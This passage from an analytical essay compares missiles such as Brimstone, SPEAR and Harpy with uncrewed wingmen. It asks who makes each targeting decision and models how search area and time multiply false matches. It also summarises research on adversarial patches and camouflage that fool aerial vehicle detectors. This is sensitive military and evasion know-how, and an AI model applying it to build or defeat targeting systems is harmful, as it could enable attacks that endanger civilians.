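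The more important difference is a two-way data link. Barton says it can be used to update the missile in flight, give it a different target or call off the attack. An aircrew apparently could do none of these things after releasing an early Brimstone.

A missile with this range needs such a link. If SPEAR flies at 250 metres a second, a reasonable guess for a small turbojet missile, it takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. In that time, a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel more than three kilometres. Without an update, the column could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. If someone sends a fresh position one minute before the missile arrives, the circle shrinks to less than one square kilometre. The link thus lets a person keep the search box small.

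An abort command is useful only to someone who knows that something has gone wrong. Barton does not mention a picture from the seeker, so a pilot may have to rely on other aircraft to notice that a bus has joined the column. An enemy can also jam the link, so someone must decide before launch whether the missile then continues or aborts its attack. Public descriptions of SPEAR do not specify this rule.

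They also do not make clear whether SPEAR selects its own targets. According to the RAF, SPEAR maps the target area, then uses the radar imagery to engage the target. This could describe a seeker that finds one assigned vehicle, or one that accepts any valid match, as Brimstone does in radar mode. The hardware would probably support either.

SPEAR is also not yet in service. The first guided firing, from a Typhoon in Sweden in 2024, used no live warhead and tested the missile's release and controlled flight. An F-35B first flew with the missile on 20 January 2026, carrying four in one of its two weapons bays. Breaking Defense's *F-35B conducts flight test with British SPEAR mini-cruise missile* (2026) notes that this was four years later than planned. Technical problems caused the first delay, and a late upgrade to the F-35 delayed the missile further.

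MBDA is nevertheless starting low-rate production of SPEAR this year, after a series of flight trials that Aviation Week's *MBDA Advances Spear Missile Into Production* (2026) describes as successful. In July the company hoped to have the missile certified for integration on British F-35Bs by the end of 2026, so that full testing could begin. In April the defence minister Luke Pollard gave 2028–29 as the target for fielding it on the F-35, though The Aviationist expects full service entry only in the early 2030s. Britain plans to buy StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, to fill the gap. Unlike Brimstone, SPEAR has not been used in war, so neither side of the argument can cite its combat record.

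### Missiles that trade targets

MBDA also wants SPEAR missiles to share information in flight with one another and with the launch aircraft, under a system it calls Orchestrike. In the plan described by Aviation Week (2024), mission-planning software scores each target by priority before an attack. If the enemy shoots down the missile heading for the most important target, the system redirects one heading for a less important target. The missiles can also change route to avoid air defences and adjust their speed or path to arrive together.

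Suppose a pilot fires three missiles at a radar, a command vehicle and a missile launcher, in that order of priority, and each missile has a 70 per cent chance of getting through. Without Orchestrike, each target has a 70 per cent chance of taking a hit. With it, the radar escapes only if the enemy stops all three missiles, so its chance of taking a hit rises to 97 per cent. The command vehicle's chance rises to 78 per cent, because two missiles have to get through. The launcher's falls to 34 per cent, because all three have to. (This assumes that losses are independent and happen early enough for the remaining missiles to change course.)

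In this example, the expected number of hits is 2.1 with or without Orchestrike, but Orchestrike moves the hits towards the top of the list. It also more than doubles the launcher crew's chance of escaping. Nobody decides during the attack to spare this crew, though someone did set the priorities that made their escape likely.

MBDA states that Orchestrike will not seek out new targets and will operate only within the boundaries of operator input. If that input is a list of particular vehicles, a person has selected every target, and the missiles only determine which to attack after a loss. The American definitions would count this as semi-autonomous. Orchestrike would then leave less to the machine than a Brimstone area attack does, even though it is much more sophisticated. But the input could also be a search area and a target profile. The missiles would then divide up objects they had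 found themselves, and MBDA could still truthfully say they had stayed within the operator's boundaries.

It also matters where the reassignment takes place. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the usual ways of coordinating a group of machines. A central planner can find a good solution quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth and is vulnerable if communications fail. Alternatively, the machines can agree among themselves by voting or by a kind of auction, which needs less bandwidth but may take several rounds. If the planner is in the launch aircraft, the pilot could in principle approve each swap, but if the missiles hold an auction, the pilot may only learn of the result afterwards.

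The same data link can therefore give a person more control than a Brimstone crew had, or let the missiles make more decisions among themselves. The difference lies in the software and the crew's orders, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal it. Greg Nunn of MBDA told Aviation Week that the link already planned for SPEAR would support some of the first Orchestrike functions, and that later versions would add more. At that stage, MBDA was demonstrating Orchestrike with simulated missiles and real data-link hardware, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had contributed £3.5 million. A written answer in September 2025, cited by The Aviationist, confirmed that Britain plans to use Orchestrike on SPEAR and a larger cruise missile, STRATUS LO.

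### Harpy and the cancelled loitering munitions

Long before SPEAR, engineers had another way to deal with a target whose position was uncertain. They let the weapon wait for it. During the 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel suppressed Syrian air defences with decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals. It drew on that experience to develop Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself.

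As Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, a loitering anti-radar weapon flies to a preset area using satellite coordinates or a programmed route, then switches on a seeker that detects radar transmissions. If it detects several radars, it can rank them by rules that people programmed beforehand. If it cannot find a high-priority radar, it moves on to a secondary one. It then dives into the radar and explodes. A radar crew can often protect themselves from an ordinary anti-radar missile by switching off the radar, because the missile has only minutes to find a signal, but a loitering weapon can keep circling until they switch it on again. The newest version, Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours.

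Harpy's target profile has an advantage over Brimstone's because it matches a transmission rather than a shape, and few civilians operate anything that transmits like an air-defence radar. However, the match does not show what is beside the radar, which could change many times during a nine-hour flight.

Most loitering munitions leave target selection to a person. In their 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four operational types, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack a target without help after launch. Three of the four also had a human-supervised mode, and their users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator watched through the weapon's cameras and could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

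Involving a person can widen the range of targets as well as narrow it. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used one of these weapons, the Harop, against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with a person in control. One was a bus full of volunteers. Brimstone's software rejects buses, so a Brimstone in radar mode would be expected to fly past. The operators presumably attacked because they had some reason to think they knew who was on board, which a radar profile cannot show.

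Germany, Britain and the United States also tried to develop loitering weapons that selected their own targets, and cancelled them all. Germany had Taifun, Britain had the Battlefield Loitering Artillery Direct Effect weapon (BLADE), and the United States had the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) and the Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System (NLOS-LS). Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the cancellations to technical problems, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting, and call the controversy a key reason.

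These cancellations could weaken the precedent argument. Britain kept Brimstone, which searches for seconds, and dropped BLADE, which would have searched for longer. If unease about autonomous targeting was the reason, the ministry had already seen an important difference between two weapons that both selected targets. But there is little evidence that it was the reason. The only specific reaction Boulanin and Verbruggen report is the US Air Force's reluctance to have a weapon it could not control at all times. This fits LOCAAS, an Air Force project that ended in 2007, but it cannot explain the US Army's decision on NLOS-LS, let alone decisions in Berlin and London. They suggest that diplomats should learn more about the debate around LOCAAS, so they evidently did not consider the matter settled.

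Even if unease contributed, it might have been about losing control for half an hour rather than about machines selecting targets at all. A data link like SPEAR's would have addressed the first worry but not the second.

### Remote carriers and the RAF's tiers

Remote carriers come closer still to being both missile and aircraft. France, Germany and Spain planned them as part of the Future Combat Air System, a joint programme built around a new crewed fighter. MBDA took on the expendable type and Airbus the larger, more expensive type that returns. AIN's *FCAS Expendable Remote Carrier On Course For 2029 Demo* (2023) describes MBDA's design as about 400 kilograms, four metres long and able to fly for about an hour. Fighters, transport aircraft, ships, submarines and land vehicles could all launch it.

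Aviation Week's *Europe’s Future Combat Aircraft Advances Toward Demonstrator Flights* compares the remote carrier's airframe to a cruise missile with retractable wings. It could carry sensors, a jammer, a communications relay or a weapon. AIN points out that this variety would leave an enemy unsure what the machine was for, and therefore whether to fire a missile at it. The plan also included "selectable degrees of autonomous operation" to reduce the fighter crew's workload, but this does not establish whether any of them would include selecting targets.

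SPEAR-EW, a version of SPEAR, has a similar role. It carries electronic equipment instead of a warhead, and flies in a salvo with ordinary SPEAR missiles to jam, decoy and deceive air-defence radars so the others can get through. It looks like a missile, is released from a fighter like one and does not come back, but it does the same job as a remote carrier fitted with a jammer and is not meant to strike anything. Airbus once proposed a large remote carrier whose possible loads included four SPEAR-EWs, two Meteor air-to-air missiles or two smaller remote carriers, according to briefing slides that Airforce Technology describes.

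Tests have so far concentrated on launching the carriers and flying them together. In December 2022 the German armed forces and several partners launched a demonstrator from a flying A400M transport and operated it in the air (Airbus, 2022). In November 2025, Military Aerospace's *SATNUS Completes Third FCAS Flight Campaign* (2025) reported that a Spanish consortium had flown several modified target drones in coordinated, autonomous formations. These flights are not evidence that the carriers can select targets, which is much harder than flying in formation.

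Germany and France have cancelled the fighter at the centre of the programme. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported the decision on 8 June, and work stopped the next day, according to Janes. Work on the carriers continues for now. *Remote Carrier Compact* (Δημητράτος, 2026) reports that MBDA's carrier has since passed a design review attended by representatives of all three countries, and should fly in 2029. This carrier seems to be the expendable one under a newer name.

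It is not clear which aircraft will carry MBDA's remote carrier. In 2023, MBDA was waiting to learn the size of the new fighter's weapons bay before it finalised the design. The contracts for the present phase expire at the end of the year, although Airbus' *A system of systems with the NGWS at its core* describes the wider network as continuing "as originally planned". Airbus also promises that remote carriers will operate with a high degree of autonomy but "always under human control". British ministers gave much the same assurance while Brimstone, which can select objects within a set area, was in service, so the phrase does not rule out a machine that does this.

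Airbus now offers two wingmen. *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the U740 Valkyrie, an American airframe with an Airbus mission system. The U760 Ravenstorm is a larger European design, which Army Recognition (2026) saw as a full-scale mock-up in Berlin. The table also includes Britain's StormFighter, for which the government has announced dates but no dimensions.

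| Machine | Size | Comes back? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | About 100 kg | No | Starting low-rate production; F-35B trials continuing |
| SPEAR-EW | Based on SPEAR | No | In development |
| MBDA's expendable carrier | 400 kg, 4 m (2023 plan) | No | Design review passed; first flight planned for 2029 |
| U740 Valkyrie | About 9 m long | Yes | First flew in Europe in October; combat-ready version planned by 2029 |
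| U760 Ravenstorm | 6 tonnes, 13 m | Yes | Mock-up; service planned by 2032 |
| StormFighter | Not announced | Yes | Demonstrator due to fly in 2027 |

The RAF's 2024 strategy sorts uncrewed platforms into three tiers by how readily the RAF can accept losing them, which avoids the question of what counts as an aircraft. A disposable platform may fly only one mission or a few. The RAF expects an attritable platform to survive its missions, but can accept losses. A survivable platform is valuable enough that losing it would significantly affect how the RAF chose to fight. MBDA's expendable carrier would presumably be disposable, and SPEAR-EW would also fit that tier if the RAF called it a platform.

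These tiers are useful for deciding how many machines to buy and where to risk them, but they don't determine who selects the target. Both disposable and survivable drones could either wait for a pilot's approval before every attack or attack without it. The tiers might still have an indirect influence, because commanders who expect to lose a cheap machine within the hour may be less willing to give it a good data link, and a machine without a link has to do more by itself.

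### Where a munition might end and an aircraft begin

Whether a machine comes back does not reliably separate missiles from aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that some of the larger loitering munitions can return to base if they find no target, while MBDA's expendable carrier, which its makers class as an aircraft, would not return even from a reconnaissance flight. Adding a parachute can also make a machine recoverable. In an early trial that Airbus (2022) described, an A400M released a drone that stood in for a remote carrier, and shortly afterwards the drone parachuted safely to the ground.

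Endurance does not separate munitions from aircraft either. Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours, while the expendable carrier would fly for about one, so any minimum flight time that classed the carrier as an aircraft would also class Harpy NG as one. The small American Switchblade, another loitering munition, lasts only ten minutes. Endurance varies continuously, though it may matter a great deal because it affects how long a machine can search.

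Carrying weapons does not reliably distinguish an aircraft from a munition. Most wingmen carry them, but a remote carrier with only a camera or a jammer does not, and some missiles do. The dispensers that competed with Brimstone in the 1990s would have scattered self-guided bomblets over a column. One version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile held 166 bomblets and could release them over several targets on a single flight.

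That Tomahawk also shows that a munition can attack more than once, while a wingman with a single missile can attack only once before it has to land and rearm. The number of attacks is still a more promising test than most, because a machine that can attack again needs some way to determine whether it should. The Tomahawk did not need one, since people had programmed all its targets before launch. Counting attacks does not show who makes the second decision, which is what matters.

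Price distinguishes cheap missiles from expensive jets but does not classify the machines in between. Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie's airframe, has spoken of an eventual price of about $2 million per aircraft if it is built in large numbers, though early aircraft cost more. The US military has paid more than that for each LRASM anti-ship missile. Unit price also depends on the size of the order, which has no bearing on whether a machine is a missile or an aircraft.

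Size is also an unreliable way to tell a missile from an uncrewed aircraft. It clearly separates the Ravenstorm from SPEAR, since the Ravenstorm weighs as much as 60 of the missiles. But the Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, weighs about 1,300 kilograms, three times as much as MBDA's remote carrier, and is about a metre longer. The method of takeoff does not distinguish them either. *U740-Valkyrie Loyal Wingman rockets into maiden flight* (Szondy, 2026) describes how the Valkyrie took off in October with a rocket booster, and a missile can leave a ship in the same way.

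A better test is whether the machine destroys itself in the attack. This is close to what most people mean by a munition, and it correctly classes Harpy as a munition and the Ravenstorm as an aircraft. But the answer can change with the payload. MBDA's carrier would destroy itself in an attack if it carried a warhead, but not if it carried a camera. SPEAR destroys itself against its target, while SPEAR-EW, which has nearly the same body, presumably runs out of fuel and falls. If changing the payload can turn a munition into an aircraft, the difference between the two is not enough to justify rejecting the third step.

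A Ravenstorm is still not the same as a Brimstone. There is no exact point at which a missile becomes a wingman, but people can have good reasons to treat the two differently. Someone can accept the missile and refuse the wingman, but has to identify what the wingman would do that the missile does not, such as searching for longer or timing its own shots. Different category names are not enough to justify the distinction. A treaty that restricted only "aircraft" would also give manufacturers a reason to sell an armed machine with nine hours' endurance as a munition. The American directive avoids this problem because its definitions apply to any weapon system.

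### SPEAR on the Gambit 6

In a memorandum of understanding of 20 July 2026, MBDA and General Atomics agreed to work on putting SPEAR on two uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-9B (which the RAF calls Protector) and the Gambit 6. General Atomics designed the Gambit 6 for electronic warfare, attacks on air defences and strikes from a distance. sUAS News' *GA-ASI and MBDA Commit To Weapons Collaboration* (2026) reproduces the companies' announcement, in which David Alexander of General Atomics called the step "a very natural extension" of their earlier work on Brimstone and Protector. The announcement gives no date for a first firing and does not specify who would authorise a launch from the Gambit 6.

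The plan was not a surprise, since Airbus had displayed its Ravenstorm mock-up beside SPEAR and Meteor missiles the month before (SOFX, 2026). The memorandum means that three very different aircraft may eventually launch the same missile. An F-35B has a pilot on board, and an MQ-9B has a crew watching its cameras. The Gambit 6 would fly itself, directed by someone in another aircraft or on the ground.

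An F-35B pilot who launches SPEAR can use its data link to redirect the missile or call it off. If a Gambit 6 launches it, the link runs first to the aircraft's computer, and a person can intervene only through a second link, from the Gambit 6 to a crewed fighter or ground station. If enemy jamming left each link working 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would work together only 81 per cent of the time. The missile might instead connect directly to the fighter or to a wider network, but the companies have not described this arrangement for the Gambit 6.

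The pilot's orders would determine how much the two machines select. The pilot might identify one radar vehicle and order the Gambit 6 to attack it, in which case a person has selected the target and the missile only has to find it. Alternatively, the pilot might assign an area and a type of target. The aircraft would then use its own sensors to select a vehicle, and SPEAR would home in on it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a similar British research project, in which a larger drone would identify a target and hand it over to a smaller one.

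The third possibility is that the aircraft detects signs of air defences in a valley, draws a search box around them and launches a SPEAR that accepts the first valid match inside. This assumes that SPEAR can work like Brimstone in radar mode, which is not publicly established. If it can, the missile would do only what Brimstone did at Sebha. But at Sebha, NATO had found the vehicles and the Tornado crews had entered the search settings, which was much of the reason for regarding the attack as acceptable. If a Gambit 6 replaced the Tornado, software could draw the search box as well.

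## Time, area and the decisions that move from person to machine

A Brimstone in radar mode crosses a four-kilometre search box in less than twelve seconds. A wingman that patrols a valley for half an hour searches for at least 150 times as long, and probably over much more ground. According to the third step of the precedent argument, the extra time and area do not make the wingman different in kind from the missile. One way to test that claim is to separate the decisions in an attack and see which of them a person still makes.

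The time a weapon spends searching and the area it searches matter more than its total flight time. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a cruise missile can fly for several hours, by which time the people who launched it may know little about what is happening at the target. But a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates does not search for anything on the way.

Two weapons that attack radars show how large the difference can be. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. That gives a radar about 33 times as long to switch on, and civilians as much extra time to move near the radar. The newest Harpy can loiter even longer. The article compares loitering munitions to airborne mines because both wait for a sensor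 to detect something that matches their intended target.

### Who makes each decision

The table shows who decides each part of an attack in six arrangements. "People" includes the engineers who write a target profile as well as commanders and crews.

| Arrangement | Target type | Area | Moment of release | Individual object | Check for civilians | Abort after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
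| Brimstone, laser mode | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew, up to impact | Crew, by moving the laser spot |
| Brimstone, radar mode | People | Crew | Crew | Missile | Crew, before release | Nobody, without a data link |
| SPEAR with its link | People | Crew, with updates in flight | Crew | Crew or missile (not public) | Crew, and later if they have a current picture | Crew, while the link works |
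| Harpy | People | People | People launch it; Harpy times its dive | Harpy | People, before launch | Nobody, in autonomous use |
| Wingman firing only into boxes a pilot approved | People | Pilot, box by box | Pilot | Wingman or its missile | Pilot, at each approval | Pilot, if the missile has a link |
| Wingman choosing its own boxes | People | People set the patrol area; the wingman draws each box | Wingman | Wingman or its missile | People, before the patrol | Pilot can recall the wingman, but perhaps not its missile |

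A pilot who approves one small box and an immediate launch into it chooses the place and the moment and judges what else might be there, as the Tornado crews did at Sebha. The missile leaves from a different aircraft, but the same party makes each decision as in radar mode, so the third step of the argument holds for this kind of wingman.

The comparison with Brimstone depends on the pilot approving an immediate launch. If the pilot instead tells the wingman to fire into the box whenever a tank appears during the next six hours, the pilot has still chosen the box, but the aircraft determines when to fire, which is closer to how Harpy works.

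When the wingman sets its own search areas, it also makes the release decision. That decision is the last point at which a crew using radar mode can consider things that no target profile covers, such as whether refugees have started using the road or whether the tanks are still worth attacking. If the aircraft decides when and where to launch, people either made those judgements at the start of the patrol or did not make them at all. Brimstone has never made the release decision, so a government that has accepted only Brimstone has not accepted that a machine may make it.

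Harpy would be a better precedent. Its maker, IAI, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the sales brochure *HARPY* (2025). According to *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, people often describe it as an autonomous weapon, unlike the many later loitering munitions whose operators can stop a strike. But Harpy looks for radar transmissions, and few civilian objects emit similar signals. It can also attack only once.

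The US Air Force is, for now, cautious about its uncrewed wingmen. In February 2026 it stated that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*. The statement does not specify who chooses the individual object to be struck, nor does it commit the Air Force to the same rule in war. Meanwhile, the Air Force is buying software that lets the aircraft take complex action on basic directions from a pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

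### The British doctrine note of 2011

Less than six months before the Sebha strike, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011) discussed how far missile technology could carry over to aircraft. It is a doctrine note, meant to "energise debate" and expressly not a statement of consensus, so it is weaker evidence than settled policy would be. But it compares Brimstone with an armed uncrewed aircraft more directly than most official documents do.

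The ministry began with weapons that already fired automatically (paragraph 504). Phalanx and a related system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells had entered service after legal review, and troops were using them in Afghanistan. The ministry justified them on the grounds that a person could not react in time, and that the damage from incoming fire would outweigh any harm the guns were expected to cause. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defensive systems. This justification does not extend easily to a wingman hunting tanks, because if an aircraft can patrol for half an hour, there is usually time to consult a person before it fires.

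Paragraph 507 describes an uncrewed aircraft, much like a wingman, that watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If a person then authorises an attack, the ministry saw no difference from an attack by a crewed aircraft. It would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without asking anyone. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system could be shown to assess military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality appropriately, and the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

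That proviso sets a much higher requirement for the aircraft than anyone sets for Brimstone. The crew assess proportionality for the whole search box before they fire the missile, whose software makes no such assessment. By the ministry's own reasoning, an aircraft that fires without human approval would have to make this assessment itself.

In paragraph 508 the ministry explained why the small technical step would be hard in practice. Testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. Distinction and proportionality often involve ambiguity, and resolving that ambiguity would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which most estimates at the time put five to fifteen years away. The fifteen years ended in March 2026. AI systems can now do much that would have counted as intelligence in 2011, but there is no public evidence that software on a combat aircraft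 can reliably weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The ministry judged that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little clutter. It said data from Brimstone and from ALARM, a British missile that homed in on radars, "would have direct read-across". But it thought this was "unlikely to be of much help" to the uncrewed aircraft it expected to need, which would fly long missions over cluttered cities and coasts. It also said it did not intend to develop systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons.

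Marsh summarises the passage more loosely, as saying the ministry thinks that Brimstone itself "probably" operates with some autonomy in some settings. In the note, "probably" applies to what uncrewed aircraft could achieve, and Brimstone is a source of useful data. The ministry did not classify the missile as autonomous, so the passage is not an official admission that it is. The original wording supports the precedent argument better than Marsh's does, because it links the missile directly to the aircraft, even though the note elsewhere puts missiles in a separate category. But only engineering data carries over to the aircraft, not permission, and it carries over only to simple surroundings.

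In paragraph 510, the ministry placed responsibility on the last person to issue a command authorising a specific activity. It recognised that this assumes the machine will behave predictably afterwards, and it expected predictability to be "inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity". On a long mission in a complex setting, the responsible person would therefore have to supervise throughout, which implies a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one. The ministry also expected a complex weapon system to need a log of authorisations and decisions for any later legal inquiry.

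The early Brimstone had no such link. Presumably the ministry could tolerate this because the missile flew so briefly and searched only where the aircrew had told it to. A wingman on a six-hour patrol would lack both safeguards unless someone imposed them.

### How area and time multiply errors

A simple calculation shows why the size of the box and the length of the search matter so much. All the figures in it are invented. Call anything that is not a valid target but that the software might mistake for one a confusable object, such as a lorry or a tractor. Then:

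Expected false matches = area searched × confusable objects per square kilometre × error rate

Suppose there are 0.2 objects per square kilometre that could be mistaken for a target, and the software wrongly accepts one per cent of those it examines. A missile searching 0.5 square kilometres would make 0.001 false matches on average, or one in every thousand shots. A wingman with identical software searching 400 square kilometres, a square 20 kilometres on each side, would make 0.8 on average. If the errors are independent, the wingman has a 55 per cent chance of making at least one false match.

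This treats the patrol as a single sweep over objects that stay put. If the patrol lasts six hours and traffic brings an entirely new set of objects into the area every half-hour, the software examines twelve sets, and the expected number of false matches rises to 9.6. An aircraft carrying only four missiles cannot make that many wrongful attacks, but if there were no real tanks in the area and it fired at everything the software accepted, it would almost always use all four.

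The software is equally accurate throughout, so the difference comes entirely from how much it examines. The larger area multiplies the expected number of errors by 800, and the longer search multiplies it by another 12. Even an excellent safety record from single missile shots could therefore be weak evidence of how safe a patrol would be.

The calculation also makes the missile look better than it should, because it counts only the errors that the weapon's software makes after people have set the limits. Before a crew can draw a box of half a square kilometre, somebody has to search a much larger area to find the tanks, and that search has its own errors. If analysts mistake a line of farm vehicles for a column of armour, the box will contain only objects that the software could also mistake for tanks.

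### Smaller boxes and fresher checks

The same invented figures show how limits on time and area can bring the wingman back towards the missile.

| Arrangement | Area per approval | Sets of objects examined | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile, one box | 0.5 km² | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wingman, one approved box, immediate launch | 0.5 km² | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wingman, one approved box, approval valid for six hours | 0.5 km² | 12 | 0.012 |
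| Wingman, larger approved box, approval valid for half an hour | 20 km² | 1 | 0.04 |
| Wingman, one sweep of the patrol area | 400 km² | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wingman, six-hour patrol | 400 km² | 12 | 9.6 |

The gap disappears when the box is small and the launch is immediate. Four such launches would produce 0.004 expected false matches, the same as four missiles fired from a Tornado. That number rises as an approval covers more ground or remains valid for longer. The limit should therefore apply to the ground and time that each human check covers. A wingman can patrol all day within that limit if someone renews the check often enough.

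No pilot could check the whole patrol area this way. Checking 400 square kilometres every half-hour, in boxes of half a square kilometre, would take 9,600 checks in six hours, or one every 2.25 seconds. But the aircraft could search the whole area and contact the pilot only when its software found a match. The 9.6 false matches would then lead to 9.6 mistaken questions to the pilot, fewer than two an hour, instead of up to four wrongful attacks.

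How well this works depends on how accurately the pilot answers. A pilot who wrongly approved one in ten mistaken requests to attack would still allow about one wrongful attack per patrol, which is far worse than the missile's figure. One pilot may also direct several aircraft. Trevithick reports proposals for three to eight wingmen per crewed fighter. With eight, the pilot would receive a mistaken request roughly every five minutes, on top of the requests to attack real tanks, while also flying a fighter in combat. General Cropsey has warned that pilots could drown in data. If they did, their approval would be a less reliable check on mistaken attacks.

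Campaigners have emphasised time and area for similar reasons. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) argues that weapons now operate over such a wide scope that users may not know exactly where and when an attack will happen. Kayser's *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) says this uncertainty is especially serious over land, where there are many civilians and civilian objects, and that this is why many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before each strike. The Mini Harpy, which can fly for two hours, sends video to an operator who can stop the attack until the last moment, although its maker also advertises a "fully autonomous" option. Both modes use the same weapon over the same area, so the only difference in control is the operator's approval.

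How often the law requires a fresh check depends partly on what counts as one attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* introduces the problem with an example from the researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four more tanks, and it fires six. This could be two attacks, eight or thirteen, depending on whether one counts activations, tanks or shots. If a whole patrol is one attack, a commander could argue that a single assessment at the start was enough. If every launch is a separate attack, a wingman that chooses its own boxes would begin many attacks that no person had assessed individually. Treaty proposals that limit time and area would reduce this uncertainty without having to define a single attack.

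### Target recognition in clutter and under deception

The calculation used the same one per cent error rate wherever the aircraft flew. Recent research suggests that this is unrealistic. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network named the vehicle correctly in 96.8 per cent of new images from those settings, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from a factory site, a town and woodland.

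This was partly because the network had learned to recognise the ground. When Shaya hid everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new settings rose to 30.8 per cent, so the surroundings had been misleading the network. Shaya also tested an older set of images of ten military vehicles, on which the network scored 99.1 per cent. With the vehicle blanked out and only a thin frame of ground visible, it still scored 73.3 per cent. A network can therefore score very well in a test on one range while relying little on the vehicles themselves.

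Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward viewing angle was 15 degrees away from any in the training images, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. A missile's designers know roughly how it will approach a target and can build the library for that approach, but a patrolling aircraft encounters vehicles from many more directions and heights.

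In one experiment on gaps in the library, the network's training data showed 30 types of vehicle at the test angle but the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and mistook them for one of the 30 familiar types 89.5 per cent of the time. It did not signal that anything was unfamiliar. If a weapon's software behaved this way, it could mistake a vehicle poorly covered in its library for a well-covered one and report a confident match.

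These numbers do not measure the accuracy of Brimstone or any wingman. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, and mistaking one lorry for another would not matter for a weapon that does not attack lorries. The network also had to choose one of 40 names, whereas Brimstone's software can reject an object. The results are still a warning that accuracy in one setting may not predict accuracy in another, which fits the ministry's view in 2011 that data from uncluttered settings would not help much in cities. Longer patrols therefore have a second disadvantage, because an aircraft that covers more ground is more likely to cross surroundings where nobody has tested it.

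The problem was already known in 2017, when SIPRI reported that the performance of targeting technology declined rapidly in clutter and bad weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists low false-alarm rates in cluttered scenes and stability under electronic jamming among the requirements for a good system. Shaya's results suggest that some current systems are far from meeting these requirements, although the list itself does not measure how close they are.

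An enemy can also try to fool the software. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patterns designed to hide cars from a detector that analyses aerial photographs. In outdoor tests, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof cut the detector's confidence that an object was there to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Patterns laid on the ground around the car had worked best in simulation but did less well outdoors. The detector was an old design, and the researchers knew exactly how it worked, which an enemy might not. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a way to design camouflage that deceives detectors but looks natural to people.

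Both techniques are designed to fool cameras and might not fool radar, so an aircraft with both sensors should be harder to deceive. Because they hide vehicles, they mostly reduce the attacker's chance of success. A deception that draws fire, such as a decoy tank placed beside houses, is more dangerous for civilians. A pilot who approves each match may notice such a decoy, but cannot correct for a vehicle that the software never reports.

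### What a wingman can do that a missile cannot

So far the comparison has mostly favoured the missile, but a wingman has some advantages. If a bus stops beside a tank, the wingman can wait until the bus leaves. A Brimstone without a data link has a few seconds before it passes the target, and then it must strike something or destroy itself.

The wingman can also take a second look before firing. If its software had a one per cent chance of error on each look and the errors were independent, requiring two matches would cut the error rate to one in 10,000 and the patrol's expected false matches from 9.6 to about 0.1. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because software that mistakes a lorry for a tank will probably do so again from the same position. A second look from a different angle should help more, if the library covers that angle. Because there is no pilot on board, commanders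 can also accept more risk to the aircraft to get a closer view.

These options could affect how designers set the software. A missile that rejects a doubtful object may waste an expensive weapon and let a real tank escape, while a wingman that does so usually loses only a little time. The wingman's designers can therefore require a much closer match before it fires.

An aircraft can refer a decision to an analyst when its software reports low confidence, but Shaya's experiments show that the software may not report low confidence when it should. They also suggest a check based on viewing angle, which the aircraft can always measure. It can compare that angle with those in its library and refer the decision when the gap is large, even if the software reports high confidence.

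A pilot can also redirect the wingman or call it back. If nothing suitable appears, the wingman can land with its missiles still attached. Some munitions share part of this advantage. A crew can redirect the latest Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, and the operator of the Drone 40, a tiny Australian loitering munition, can disarm it and land it for recovery. Missiles without data links can only strike or self-destruct, but new missiles increasingly have these links.

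Whether a wingman uses any of these advantages depends on its orders. Waiting and asking take time, and Cropsey wants pilots to make "faster, better, more lethal decisions". An enemy may also jam the link. A wingman that must hold its fire when it cannot reach anyone is at least as restrained as a Brimstone that finds no match. But if it may continue on its own, an enemy can use jamming to decide when a wingman that needs approval becomes one that chooses its own boxes.

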